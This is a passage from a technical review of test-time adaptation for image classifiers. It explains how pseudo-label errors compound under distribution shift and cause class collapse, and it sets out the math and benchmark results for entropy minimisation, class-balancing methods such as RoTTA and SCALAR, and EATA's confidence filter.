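The theorem takes the error rate as given and does not explain why it would rise. To study this, Hoang and colleagues ran a simulation with these means and this update rate, both variances equal to 1, and 6,000 samples in batches of ten. In every batch they flipped 10% of the correctly labelled 1s to 0. The error rate then rose gradually, along with the share of samples labelled 0, until the two clusters had merged into one with the predicted mean and variance.

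A constant 10% disturbance causes a collapse, although a constant 10% error rate does not, because the flips add to the classifier's ordinary errors. Two bell curves of this width overlap so much that even the best classifier, with its boundary at 1, mislabels 16% of each class. The flips raise $\epsilon$ to about 22% at the start. The flipped samples also lie far to the right, so they shift the cluster for class 0 and widen it. Refitting both clusters on these labels moves the boundary from 1 to about 1.13, and the classifier then mislabels 19% of class 1 even without the flips. These extra errors shift and widen the cluster again.

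Hoang and colleagues also ran the same simulation without the flips, and the classifier stayed accurate. Its error rate was still 16%, but the errors were equally common in both directions, so they did not shift the boundary. The wrong labels harmed the classifier only when most of them were in the same direction.

The theorem overstates the harm from a small excess of ordinary errors, because its mislabelled samples pull on the other cluster as hard as average members of class 1, at a distance of 2. A real classifier's errors mostly lie near its boundary. In this example, the class-1 samples below 1 average about 0.5, so they pull on the other cluster much less. The random flips represent the worse errors that a distribution shift or a skewed stream can produce.

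### Why short tests miss the problem

The same slow decline appears in real networks. In the 20-pass tests of Hoang and colleagues, where a few classes dominate each batch, two of the methods were RoTTA and TRIBE, which both use a slowly changing teacher. Their errors were as follows:

| Visit | RoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | TRIBE, CIFAR-10-C | RoTTA, ImageNet-C | TRIBE, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 63.6% |
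| 5 | 38.2% | 16.7% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 18.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% |
| 15 | 61.7% | 18.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 70.3% | 18.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Source model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |

After one visit, each method seemed clearly successful. RoTTA became worse than the source model on the seventh visit to both sets. TRIBE's error on ImageNet-C rose by one or two points per visit for most of the first ten visits, then jumped from 79.8% to 96.5% within two visits. TRIBE was nearly stable on CIFAR-10-C, but its decline became clear when Hoang and colleagues extended that test to 40 visits. Their method, PeTTA, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and slows the updates accordingly.

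Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why an averaged teacher only delays the decline. They split each update of the student into the step that true labels would have produced, $d_n$, and the noise that wrong pseudo-labels add, $\epsilon_n$ (a change in the weights here, not an error rate):

$$\theta^s_n = \theta^s_{n-1} + d_n + \epsilon_n$$

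The teacher keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old weights at each step, often 0.999, and takes the rest from the student. After $n$ steps its weights are

$$\theta^t_n = \beta^n\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{n-i}\theta^s_i$$

The student's noise thus enters the teacher, the teacher's next labels get worse, and these add more noise to the student. Meanwhile, the original weights $\theta_0$ make up a shrinking share of the teacher. With $\beta = 0.999$, their share is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A single pass over 75,000 images in batches of 64 takes about 1,170 updates, after which the original weights still make up almost a third of the teacher.

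Their experiments support this. They kept the part of one popular method that trains the student to match the teacher, and removed the method's other safeguards. On one pass of ImageNet-C, this version reached 27.3% accuracy, against 18.0% for the source model. Its accuracy averaged 7.9% over 20 passes, and 1.6% on the CCC stream, where the source model reached 16.8%. A slower teacher with $\beta = 0.9999$ did better than a teacher with frozen weights over 20 passes but much worse over 100, so it seems to take a longer test to show that a slower average fails.

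### Self-training under gradual shift

The two-cluster model assumes that the data distribution stays fixed. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved results for a distribution that shifts gradually. At each step, a classifier labels a fresh set of unlabelled data, and a new classifier is trained to fit those labels as well as it can. Each step is a complete retraining, so it corresponds to many small updates on a stream.

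The main theorem covers two classes and linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight boundary. The weight vector has length at most $R$, which sets a target margin of $1/R$ between the boundary and the data. The loss is 0 for a point on the right side beyond the margin, 1 for a point on the wrong side, and between 0 and 1 for a point on the right side but inside the margin. The theorem assumes that no point moves further than $\rho$ in one step, that $\rho$ is smaller than the margin, that the class shares stay the same, and that at every step some linear classifier has a loss of at most $\alpha^*$.

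If the old classifier mislabels a point after the shift, that point must have been within $\rho$ of the boundary before it, or already on the wrong side. It therefore already had a loss of at least $1-\rho R$, which limits the number of wrong pseudo-labels. Each of them can then count against the new classifier twice, once because it makes a good classifier look bad and once because the new classifier may fit it. With $n$ unlabelled samples, and a constant $B$ for the size of the data, the new loss satisfies

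$$L(\theta',Q) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta,P) + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $P$ is the old distribution and $Q$ the new one.

The factor in front multiplies at every step, so the bound after $T$ steps is $\beta^{T+1}$ times the starting loss, plus a sampling term. Here $\beta = 2/(1-\rho R)$, which is unrelated to the teacher's $\beta$ above. If each shift is a fifth of the margin, $\beta$ is 2.5, and a starting loss of 1% gives a bound of 39% after three steps and 98% after four, even with unlimited data.

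Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence of shifts in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches one half, so this growth is not just the result of a pessimistic proof. When the data don't shift, the loss after $T$ steps is at most $T+1$ times the starting loss, so it grows linearly at worst. The loss stays at zero, however far the data travel in total, if it starts at zero, the classes are perfectly separable and the data are unlimited. Under the same conditions, the unadapted source model can be wrong on every sample after two steps. Kumar and colleagues also proved that when both classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal width, a nearly optimal classifier becomes exactly optimal again after each small shift, so its errors do not build up.

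Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with linear growth. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the source error and $\Delta$ the average distance between successive distributions, the final error is at most

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

The extended version, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), describes this as an exponential improvement. It predicts that there is a best number of intermediate steps between a fixed start and end. In tests on four datasets, the final error fell and then rose as the number of steps grew, as predicted.

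The linear bound limits the harm that self-training does under gradual shift, but it can't show that self-training beats leaving the model alone. The first lemma in the 2022 paper limits how much the error of any one classifier can change when the data shift. Applied to a source model that never adapts, the lemma also gives a linear bound, $\varepsilon_0 + O(T\Delta)$, without the sampling terms. Kumar and colleagues do show that self-training beats the unadapted model in their separable and Gaussian cases, under stronger assumptions.

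Their experiments show it too. In one, they trained a network to classify the gender of pupils in yearbook portraits from 1905 to 1935, then tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. In another, they trained a network on almost upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
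| Self-training on all the data at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Self-training step by step | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The next experiment used the same upright and rotated digits, but instead of turning the digits gradually, it mixed in a growing share of fully rotated ones. Step-by-step self-training now reached only 33.5% accuracy, against 33.0% for adapting directly. The share of rotated digits grew smoothly, but each one was fully rotated, so the classifier mislabelled most of them from the start. Fog that thickens over an hour resembles the gradual rotation, while a camera that takes a growing share of its pictures through a wet lens resembles the changing mixture.

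Kumar and colleagues also found that the training has to push the model to change. A classifier already agrees perfectly with its own labels, so without a limit on the weights it can reduce its loss just by scaling up its scores. In a separate set of runs on the rotated digits, removing the regularisation lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%, and replacing hard labels with soft ones lowered it to 44.1%. Arazo and colleagues had found soft labels better than hard ones, but their training included an extra term that pushed predictions towards a single class.

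*ADAPT* (2025), a malware detector, uses the theorem of Kumar and colleagues to justify pseudo-labelling. The theorem assumes that class shares stay constant, so malware would have to make up the same proportion of programs at each step, which an operator cannot take for granted.

### When errors cancel and when they compound

Self-training often helps, which is a fair objection to any account in which errors cause more errors. It helped with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, on the portraits, and on the first visit to every stream in the table of repeated visits. In the two-cluster model, a classifier that mislabelled 16% of the samples stayed accurate indefinitely. So a wrong label is not enough by itself to make errors keep growing.

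Errors tend to cancel if most of the similar samples have correct labels, because the updates from those samples act on the same weights and outweigh the wrong ones. They also cancel if the model mistakes one class for another as often as it does the reverse. Both conditions are more likely to hold when the data shift by less than the gap between the classes and the source model starts out accurate.

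Errors compound when nearly all the labels in a region are wrong, because no correctly labelled neighbours counteract them, or when one class steadily gains samples from another. Each update then makes the next batch of labels more one-sided, and larger steps make this happen sooner. The training objective also matters: according to *CLIPTTA* (2025), a method for models that match images with captions, entropy minimisation keeps reinforcing the dominant classes as the imbalance grows. CLIPTTA instead uses a loss that depends on the whole batch and can push a sample away from its pseudo-label.

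Both processes can occur in one run. RoTTA's gains on CIFAR-10-C came on the first visits and its losses on the later ones, and Niu and colleagues cite work in which prolonged entropy minimisation reversed its early gains. This is plausibly because a model that has adjusted to a corruption such as fog has little more to gain from adapting to it, while each further update can still add errors.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the outcome depends largely on the conditions of the stream. *CTTA-T* (2025) compared methods that adapt text classifiers, and on long sequences of hard tasks every method except its own collapsed. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tracked how many classes an adapting vision transformer effectively used on ImageNet-C. On balanced streams the number fell slowly and slightly. It fell more when the stream had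 a fixed class skew. When the skew kept changing and the updates were fast, it fell sharply and the model collapsed. Under fixed skew and fast updates, the unprotected model collapsed in two of three runs. Its confidence then differed from its accuracy by 0.73 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which fits the growing certainty about wrong answers that Arazo and colleagues measured in 2019.

Chance also affects whether a model collapses. The same paper tested EATA, a widely used adaptation method, on streams with changing skew. EATA was stable in all three runs with gentle updates but collapsed in four of the eight with fast updates, although the method, network and type of stream were the same each time.

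## Why some classes disappear from the predictions, and what balancing the labels does

Class collapse occurs when a model stops predicting some classes that still appear in the stream. In the formal definition of Hoang and colleagues, the probability that the model predicts any of these classes falls to zero, while the probability that their members arrive stays above zero. If one vehicle in ten is a truck and the road camera's model never predicts "truck", the model has collapsed, however well it recognises cars.

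Press and colleagues use "collapse" differently, for any model whose accuracy drops below that of the source model. A model that stops predicting one of 1,000 equally common classes loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy as a result, so it can still be far more accurate than the source model. A model can also fall below the source model while still predicting every class.

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on the original kind of data, such as clear daytime pictures. A model can forget while still beating the source model on the stream. In one test in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, an adapting vision transformer got 27.1% of the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C wrong, against 35.4% for the source model, but its error on clean images rose from about 17% to 25%.

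### Why lowering the entropy rewards collapse

A model can trivially minimise Tent's objective by collapsing, so that it predicts the same class, such as "car", with full certainty for every picture. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists this among the shortcuts to minimising entropy. Another is to inflate all the raw scores, which makes every prediction more certain without changing any answer. Press and colleagues found that the weights kept growing during entropy minimisation, but they grew steeply only after accuracy had collapsed, so this growth is unlikely to be the cause of the collapse.

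Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove a direct link between low entropy and the dominance of one class. Suppose every sample in a batch ranks the same class $k$ first. Then the average probability of that class over the batch satisfies

$$\bar p_k \ge e^{-\mathcal{L}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean entropy of the batch, the loss that Tent minimises. The proof is short. Within one prediction, no class has a higher probability than the top class, so $-\log p_c$ is at least $-\log p_{\max}$ for every class. Entropy is a weighted average of these terms, so it is also at least $-\log p_{\max}$, which means that $p_{\max} \ge e^{-H}$. The inequality survives averaging over the batch, because the average of $e^{-H}$ is never smaller than $e$ to the minus average entropy.

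When the loss is 0.80, which is the entropy of the foggy truck's prediction in the first example, the shared class has an average probability of at least 45%. This minimum rises to 90% at a loss of 0.1 and 99% at a loss of 0.01.

Kang and Guo also prove that an entropy step on a picture's raw scores raises the top class's score more than any other, so the picture keeps the same top class. This result applies to each picture on its own, but in a real network the pictures share weights, and similar pictures can still change a picture's label, as the correctly labelled trucks did in the earlier example.

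Real batches also seldom start with one class ranked first for every picture. Kang and Guo tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on CIFAR-10-C. On the corruptions where Tent collapsed, the unadapted model got 43.7% right. Ranking one class first for every picture would have given 10%, since the ten classes are equally common. The bound therefore describes the end of the process, and something else has to bring the batch to that point.

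A class can disappear from the predictions when most of the model's own labels go to another class. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) studies models that mark each pixel of an image as object or background. In the paper's simplified version, every update shifts the scores of all pixels by the same amount. The same arithmetic applies to a model that labels 60 vehicles as cars and 40 as trucks, each with a probability of 0.65. Each prediction pulls the shared shift equally hard towards its own class, so the 60 cars outweigh the 40 trucks. The update makes the car predictions more certain and the truck predictions less certain. At these levels of confidence, a more certain prediction pulls harder, so the next update is more one-sided.

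Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues prove that every prediction ends up in the majority class if all predictions start with the same confidence and it is no higher than about 68%. This holds for any step size, whether or not the labels are right. With 50 cars and 50 trucks, the pulls from the two classes cancel. Wang and colleagues add that an imbalance doesn't guarantee collapse in a real network, where pixels respond differently to the same update.

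Further training does little to help a model that has collapsed. With two classes and a gap $z$ between their scores, the entropy gradient has size $|z|\,p(1-p)$. It peaks at about 0.22, when the model is 82% confident, then falls to 0.03 at 99.3% confidence and below 0.0005 at 99.995%. When a prediction is confidently wrong, training on the true label would give a gradient close to 1. The entropy gradient is thousands of times weaker at 99.995% confidence, and it pushes the model further towards the wrong class. Hoang and colleagues regard a collapsed model as beyond recovery unless somebody resets its weights.

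### What collapse looks like

The tests in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals* follow collapse through the effective number of classes. If $\bar p(c)$ is the average probability that the model gives class $c$ over a window of recent samples, this number is

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c \bar p(c)\log \bar p(c)\Big)$$

A model that predicts ten classes equally often has an effective number of classes of 10. If "car" makes up 91% of its predictions and the other nine classes 1% each, the number is about 1.6. An operator can compute it without any true labels. But a low value can be correct when almost everything on the road is a car, and a model that uses all its classes can still be wrong about most pictures.

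In the 20-visit test on CIFAR-10-C, where RoTTA's error rose from 24.6% to 70.3%, Hoang and colleagues examined which classes the method still predicted. By the last visit it predicted "deer" for almost every animal and "airplane" for vehicles. A model that predicted only these two classes could be at most 20% accurate. RoTTA's accuracy was 29.7%, so it still classified some images from other classes correctly. The classes that merged were mostly those whose features were already similar in the source model, so the pattern of collapse is partly predictable before adaptation starts.

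Tent collapsed more completely in Kang and Guo's tests. With six of the seven image-and-caption models they tried, it collapsed on some corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, where it gave the same label to 61% to 96% of images on average.

Press and colleagues measured how this ends on long streams. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 on one full pass of ImageNet-C and on the three difficulties of CCC, whose runs are ten times as long:

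| Method | ImageNet-C, one pass | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch-normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA (an averaged teacher) | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (trains on selected predictions) | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Tent uses the same new statistics as the method in the second row and adds the entropy updates, so those updates reduced accuracy from 42.6% to 3.9%.

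Early tests could not reveal this because researchers restarted the model from its source weights before each corruption, so errors had no time to build up. The single continuous pass showed that Tent was failing, but it was too short to show the same for CoTTA, which was declining but ended above the source model, or for ETA, which looked stable throughout. Only the longer runs at constant difficulty showed that ETA's accuracy ends up close to the 0.1% that random guessing gives on 1,000 classes.

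### What sets collapse off

Collapse can begin with the shift itself, before the model has made any update. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained networks to tell tumour from normal tissue in images from one hospital and then adapted them to images from another. They compared how often a network predicted a class before and after entropy minimisation, and did the same for ImageNet-C:

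| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet to heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

They explain the collapses by the position of the classes in the network's features. The shift pushes many tumour images across the decision boundary into the cluster of normal ones. Entropy minimisation usually leaves the boundary where it is and tightens the existing clusters, so it pulls the remaining tumour images into the normal cluster too. The network's features for fog are probably similar to those for geysers, which would explain the third row. Tent ended at about 50%, no better than chance, on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs.

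These are a few chosen cases, so they don't show how much initial bias is too much. In hospital 4, the bias was 13 points and entropy minimisation reduced it. Still, the comparison suggests that an operator who knows roughly how common each class should be could do a quick check before switching adaptation on, by counting how often the source model predicts each class on the new data.

Class skew immediately spoils the statistics of networks with batch normalisation. On the skewed CIFAR-10-C stream of Hoang and colleagues, CoTTA and EATA had errors of about 82% on the first visit, against 43.5% for the source model. Skew also gives the majority class more influence on the weights. In the segmentation tests of Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, background fills most of a typical skin-lesion image. Tuning the text side of the model by entropy left almost no overlap between the predicted and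 true lesions, with a score of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy adaptation of the normalisation layers lowered the overlap from 0.486 to 0.427 on these images, but raised it on a set with more balanced images.

Without batch normalisation, skewed classes can be harmless for a while. Nielen and colleagues ran Tent on a vision transformer with the classes arriving one after another. Its accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 51.9% for Tent on an ordinary mixed stream and 39.8% for the source model.

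**Fast updates** can cause collapse even on a balanced stream. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals* reports that Tent on a ResNet-50 had an error of 67.5% on ImageNet-C at its best learning rate. The error rose to 88.3% at 320 times that rate and 95.9% at 600 times, and all runs at these two rates collapsed, though nobody would choose such high rates in practice. On a skewed stream, a much smaller change was enough. A vision transformer was stable with slow updates, but collapsed in two of three runs when the learning rate was 20 times higher and its teacher followed the student more quickly.

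Small batches are a problem mainly for methods that estimate the class mix from each batch, because four pictures cannot show how common each of 100 classes is. Kang and Guo found that weakening their balancing term for small batches raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 21 points at a batch size of four. ROID corrects its predictions with a class mix estimated from the current batch, and its accuracy fell to 0.1% in the ImageNet-C tests of Nielen and colleagues when images came one at a time. Tent, which makes no such estimate, did about as well with single images as with batches of 64 on the same vision transformer.

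### Balancing the samples

If a majority class among the labels causes the collapse, an obvious defence is to train on equal numbers of each class. The true classes are unknown, so every such method balances the predicted classes.

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) trains on a memory of 64 past samples instead of the latest batch. Each new sample enters the memory until it is full. After that, a new sample replaces a random sample from the largest predicted class if it belongs to a different class. If it belongs to the largest class, it replaces a random member of that class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is how many samples of that class are in memory and $n$ is how many have appeared in the stream so far. For example, if cars are the largest class and the memory holds 40 of them, a bus always replaces a car, while the 400th car gets in with a probability of 10%. The rule keeps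 the predicted classes balanced and spreads the stored cars evenly over the time since the stream began.

On a class-skewed CIFAR-10-C stream, this method had an error of 21.1%, about 15 points below the best earlier method. On a shuffled stream, its error was about the same as that of the best competing method, at 17.6% to 17.8%. Gong and colleagues also replaced the normalisation layers, so the memory accounts for only part of the gain.

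Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, introduced RoTTA, which gives each predicted class an equal share of the memory and prefers recent, confident samples. Each stored sample has a score

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}} + \frac{U}{\log C}$$

where $A$ is its age, $N$ the size of the memory, $U$ the entropy of its prediction and $C$ the number of classes. The samples with high scores leave first. A brand-new sample with half the maximum entropy scores 1.0. One of age $N$ with a tenth of the maximum entropy scores 0.83, so the older but more certain sample stays.

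RoTTA started well on the skewed CIFAR-10-C stream, where CoTTA and EATA failed at once, which suggests that its memory and steadier normalisation statistics can help considerably. They are not enough, though, because its performance later declined. On CCC the decline came sooner. Hoang and colleagues found that RoTTA's error passed the source model's 83% within 13,400 updates and reached 100% after about 40,000.

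Yuan and colleagues warn that overly aggressive updates make the balance of RoTTA's memory unreliable. The memory holds equal numbers of samples that the model labels "car" and "truck". Once the model labels foggy trucks as cars, trucks fill the car slots, and the counts still look balanced. RoTTA may also keep old or doubtful samples, because it puts balance ahead of freshness. *BP-TTA* (2026) argues that training batches drawn only from memory lag behind when conditions change often. Its method instead removes some samples of the common classes from the incoming batch and adds stored samples of the rare ones.

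Another approach keeps every sample and changes its weight. Nielen and colleagues divide each sample's entropy loss by the number of classes times the recent share of its predicted class. For hospital 5, where the network calls 85% of images normal, a "normal" image gets a weight of 0.59 and a "tumour" image a weight of 3.3. With this change, the predictions did not collapse for any pair of hospitals, and the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 across the pairs was 96.5%, against 87.9% with Tent. The running average of class shares needs to change slowly when there are many classes. When the 1,000 ImageNet classes arrived one after another, the weighted method reached 56.2% on a vision transformer with a slow running average but only 42.2% with a faster one, below Tent's 53.0%.

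### Balancing the labels over a window

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals* proposes SCALAR, which changes the pseudo-labels themselves. It keeps the teacher's raw scores for the latest 1,024 samples and turns them into a table of probabilities, with one row per sample and one column per class. Sinkhorn balancing then alternates between scaling each column to a target total, by default the same for every class, and scaling each row so that its probabilities again add up to 1. After five rounds, the rows for the current batch become its soft pseudo-labels. Half of the student's loss comes from these labels and half from the teacher's original predictions.

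Suppose the window holds four pictures and two classes, and the model gives "car" the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The car column adds up to 3 and the truck column to 1, while the target is 2 each. The software multiplies the car column by 2/3 and the truck column by 2, and then rescales the rows. The probabilities for "car" become 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.33, and after another round 0.73, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.31. The last two pictures are now labelled "truck" instead of "car". SCALAR also sharpens the probabilities before balancing, which this example leaves out.

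Balancing corrects the labels if those two vehicles are trucks in fog, but it creates two errors if all four are cars. For balancing to help, the model must also still give real cars a higher probability of "car" than it gives mislabelled trucks. Otherwise, balancing changes the labels of the wrong pictures.

The tests used ImageNet-C streams in which 50 classes supplied 84% of the images, and a different set of 50 dominated under each corruption. The table shows the error on the corrupted images, averaged over three runs:

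| Updates | No balancing | Equal target for all classes | True class shares as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Slow | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

With fast updates, none of the balanced runs collapsed. A control that sharpened the labels without balancing them collapsed as often as the unprotected model, so the balancing prevented the collapse. With slow updates the model was stable without balancing, and aiming for equal class frequencies made it slightly worse. Medium-speed updates with balancing gave the lowest errors, so in practice balancing lets an operator adapt the model somewhat faster with less risk of collapse. On the usual balanced stream, SCALAR lowered the error only from 38.1% to 36.1%. The window also has to be long enough, since with 512 samples for 1,000 classes the error was 38.2% and the gain was lost.

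SCALAR also helps when added to EATA, which trains only on predictions that are confident and unlike earlier ones. With fast updates on a stream whose skew changed, adding SCALAR cut EATA's error from 77.0% to 57.0% and the number of collapsed runs from four of eight to none. These tests switched off the penalty that keeps EATA's weights close to the original ones, so they overstate how fragile full EATA is. EATA with gentle updates and no balancing had an error of 50.8%, so slowing the updates helped more than balancing did. Combining the two gave 49.6%.

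When the same 50 classes dominated for five passes, EATA's error rose from 58.1% on the first pass to 78.6% on the fifth. With SCALAR, the error stayed at about 49%.

An equal target is a false description of a stream in which most classes never appear. Another test removed the other 950 classes altogether, so the equal target assigned 95% of the label mass to classes that were absent:

| Method | Gentle updates, pass 1 | Gentle updates, pass 5 | Fast updates, pass 1 | Fast updates, pass 5 |
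|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 51.2% | 44.2% | 70.7% | 76.9% |
| EATA with equal target | 51.6% | 48.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| EATA with true class shares | 51.8% | 42.6% | 54.6% | 37.3% |

With gentle updates, EATA learned to specialise in the 50 classes, and the equal target had lowered its score by 4.5 points by the fifth pass. With fast updates, the equal target prevented both the collapse and any improvement. Using the true class shares as the target worked best in both cases, but an operator without labels would not know them. Each figure averages only two runs.

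Kang and Guo try to estimate the target from the stream. Their loss adds a penalty to the entropy, with weight $\lambda$, for the distance between the batch's average prediction and a reference mix of classes. Its effect is easiest to see in the worst case, where all predictions in the batch are identical and the reference is uniform over $K$ classes. The loss is then

$$H + \lambda(\log K - H) = (1-\lambda)H + \lambda\log K$$

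If $\lambda$ is below 1, the loss is lowest when the entropy is zero, and the model still collapses. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it is lowest when the prediction spreads evenly over all classes. Kang and Guo prove the corresponding result for any reference that gives every class a positive share. On the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent collapsed on CLIP, their method reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 23.1% for Tent and 43.7% without adaptation.

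Kang and Guo build the reference from the order in which the source model ranks the classes on the first few batches, rather than from the model's average probabilities, which the shift has already biased. Accuracy with this reference was within 0.1 points of accuracy with the true class mix. However, the classes in those benchmarks are about equally common, and the formula allows the most common class in the reference to exceed the rarest by at most 17%, so the target is nearly equal for all classes. It could not match the class mix on a road that carries mostly trucks at four in the morning. For streams where the classes come in long runs, they add a small memory of past samples.

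## Training only on confident labels

With a confidence filter, the model still labels every picture but trains only on those it labels with confidence. The filter doesn't change the labels themselves. Balancing, by contrast, controls how much each class contributes to training.

The case for filtering depends on three assumptions. Confident labels must be right far more often than doubtful ones, even after a distribution shift. The images that pass the filter must be numerous and varied enough to teach the model about the new conditions. The confidence threshold must also correspond to the same level of accuracy as the model changes.

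### How EATA selects its samples

EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, introduced, starts from Tent's entropy loss and gives each sample a weight. For $K$ classes and a prediction with entropy $H(x)$, the weight is

$$w(x)=\begin{cases} e^{E_0-H(x)} & \text{if } H(x)<E_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } E_0=0.4\ln K$$

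The highest possible entropy is $\ln K$, so the limit is 40% of the maximum. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it is about 2.76. If the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, the top class needs a probability of about 0.69 for the prediction to pass. But a prediction split evenly among 15 classes has an entropy of 2.71 and also passes, so the limit does not guarantee that one class is more likely than the rest. The weight rises from 1 for a sample just under the limit to about 16 for a completely certain one.

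EATA then drops samples that resemble what it has already learned from. It keeps a running average $m$ of the predictions it has trained on, in which each new batch counts for 10%, and accepts a prediction $p$ only if

$$\cos(p,m)<\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Niu and colleagues designed this test to save computation, but it does two other things as well. When the average is spread evenly over the classes, the cosine depends only on how concentrated the prediction is. With the ImageNet settings, the squares of the probabilities must then add up to more than 0.4. The 15-way split reaches 0.07 and fails, so the redundancy test also tests confidence. It balances classes too. If the average is nearly even, it rejects a certain prediction for any class whose recent share is more than about 1.6 times the even share.

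Suppose the road camera's model has ten classes, which puts the entropy limit at 0.92. The truck in fog that it labels car 0.7, truck 0.2 and bus 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80, so it passes the entropy test. If the model's average prediction is spread evenly over the classes, the cosine between this prediction and the average is 0.43, which is too high for the redundancy test, and the image is rejected. If the model had given car 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the cosine would have been 0.39, and the model would have trained on the wrong label with a weight of 1.3.

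The last part of EATA is a penalty on leaving the original weights $\theta^o$:

$$\beta\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^o)^2$$

The importance $\omega_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affects the source model's predictions on a small set of unlabelled pictures that resemble the training data. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 such pictures and found that a few hundred were enough. ETA is the method without this penalty, and comparing the two shows how much the filter achieves alone.

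### Whether confident labels are right

Niu and colleagues sorted noisy ImageNet-C images by entropy and let a ResNet-50 adapt to different fractions of them. The low-entropy images helped more, and including those with very high entropy lowered the accuracy. They then tested the parts of the filter on 50,000 images with the harshest level of the same noise:

| The model trains on | Error | Images used |
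|---|---|---|
| Every image (Tent) | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| Images under the entropy limit, weighted | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| The same, without redundant images | 65.0% | 19,121 |

The full filter lowered the error and cut the number of training images by more than 60%. With the entropy limit alone, the model labelled 17,150 images correctly (34.3%) but trained on 26,694, so at least 9,544 of its training labels were wrong, even if every correct label passed. The entropy limit therefore raised label accuracy from 34% across all images to at most 64% among those that passed.

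*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels selected by a stricter filter, DeYO, with the true labels on four datasets. A similar share, only about 60% to 70%, were correct. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeYO selected 28% of the images, but only 15% of all images were both selected and correctly labelled, so nearly half of its training labels there were wrong.

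Under some shifts, the most confident labels are the least accurate. In the *Waterbirds* test, a network learns to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which the background usually matches the bird. The test images include mismatches, such as a landbird in front of a lake. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that in the group where the network did worst, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy (the most confident predictions) had the lowest accuracy, so an entropy filter would select the labels most likely to be wrong. Heat maps of the network's attention showed that it relied more on the background when it was confidently wrong and on the bird when it was confidently right.

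The paper explains this with a linear classifier for two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, which multiplies a picture's features $v(x)$ by its weights to get a score. A step that lowers the entropy moves the weights in the direction $\hat y\,v(x)$, where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label. The gap between the average scores of the two true classes therefore changes in proportion to

$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot(\bar v_+-\bar v_-)$$

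where $\bar v_+$ and $\bar v_-$ are the average features of the two classes in the stream. If this number is negative, the update pushes the classes closer together, and the paper calls the sample harmful.

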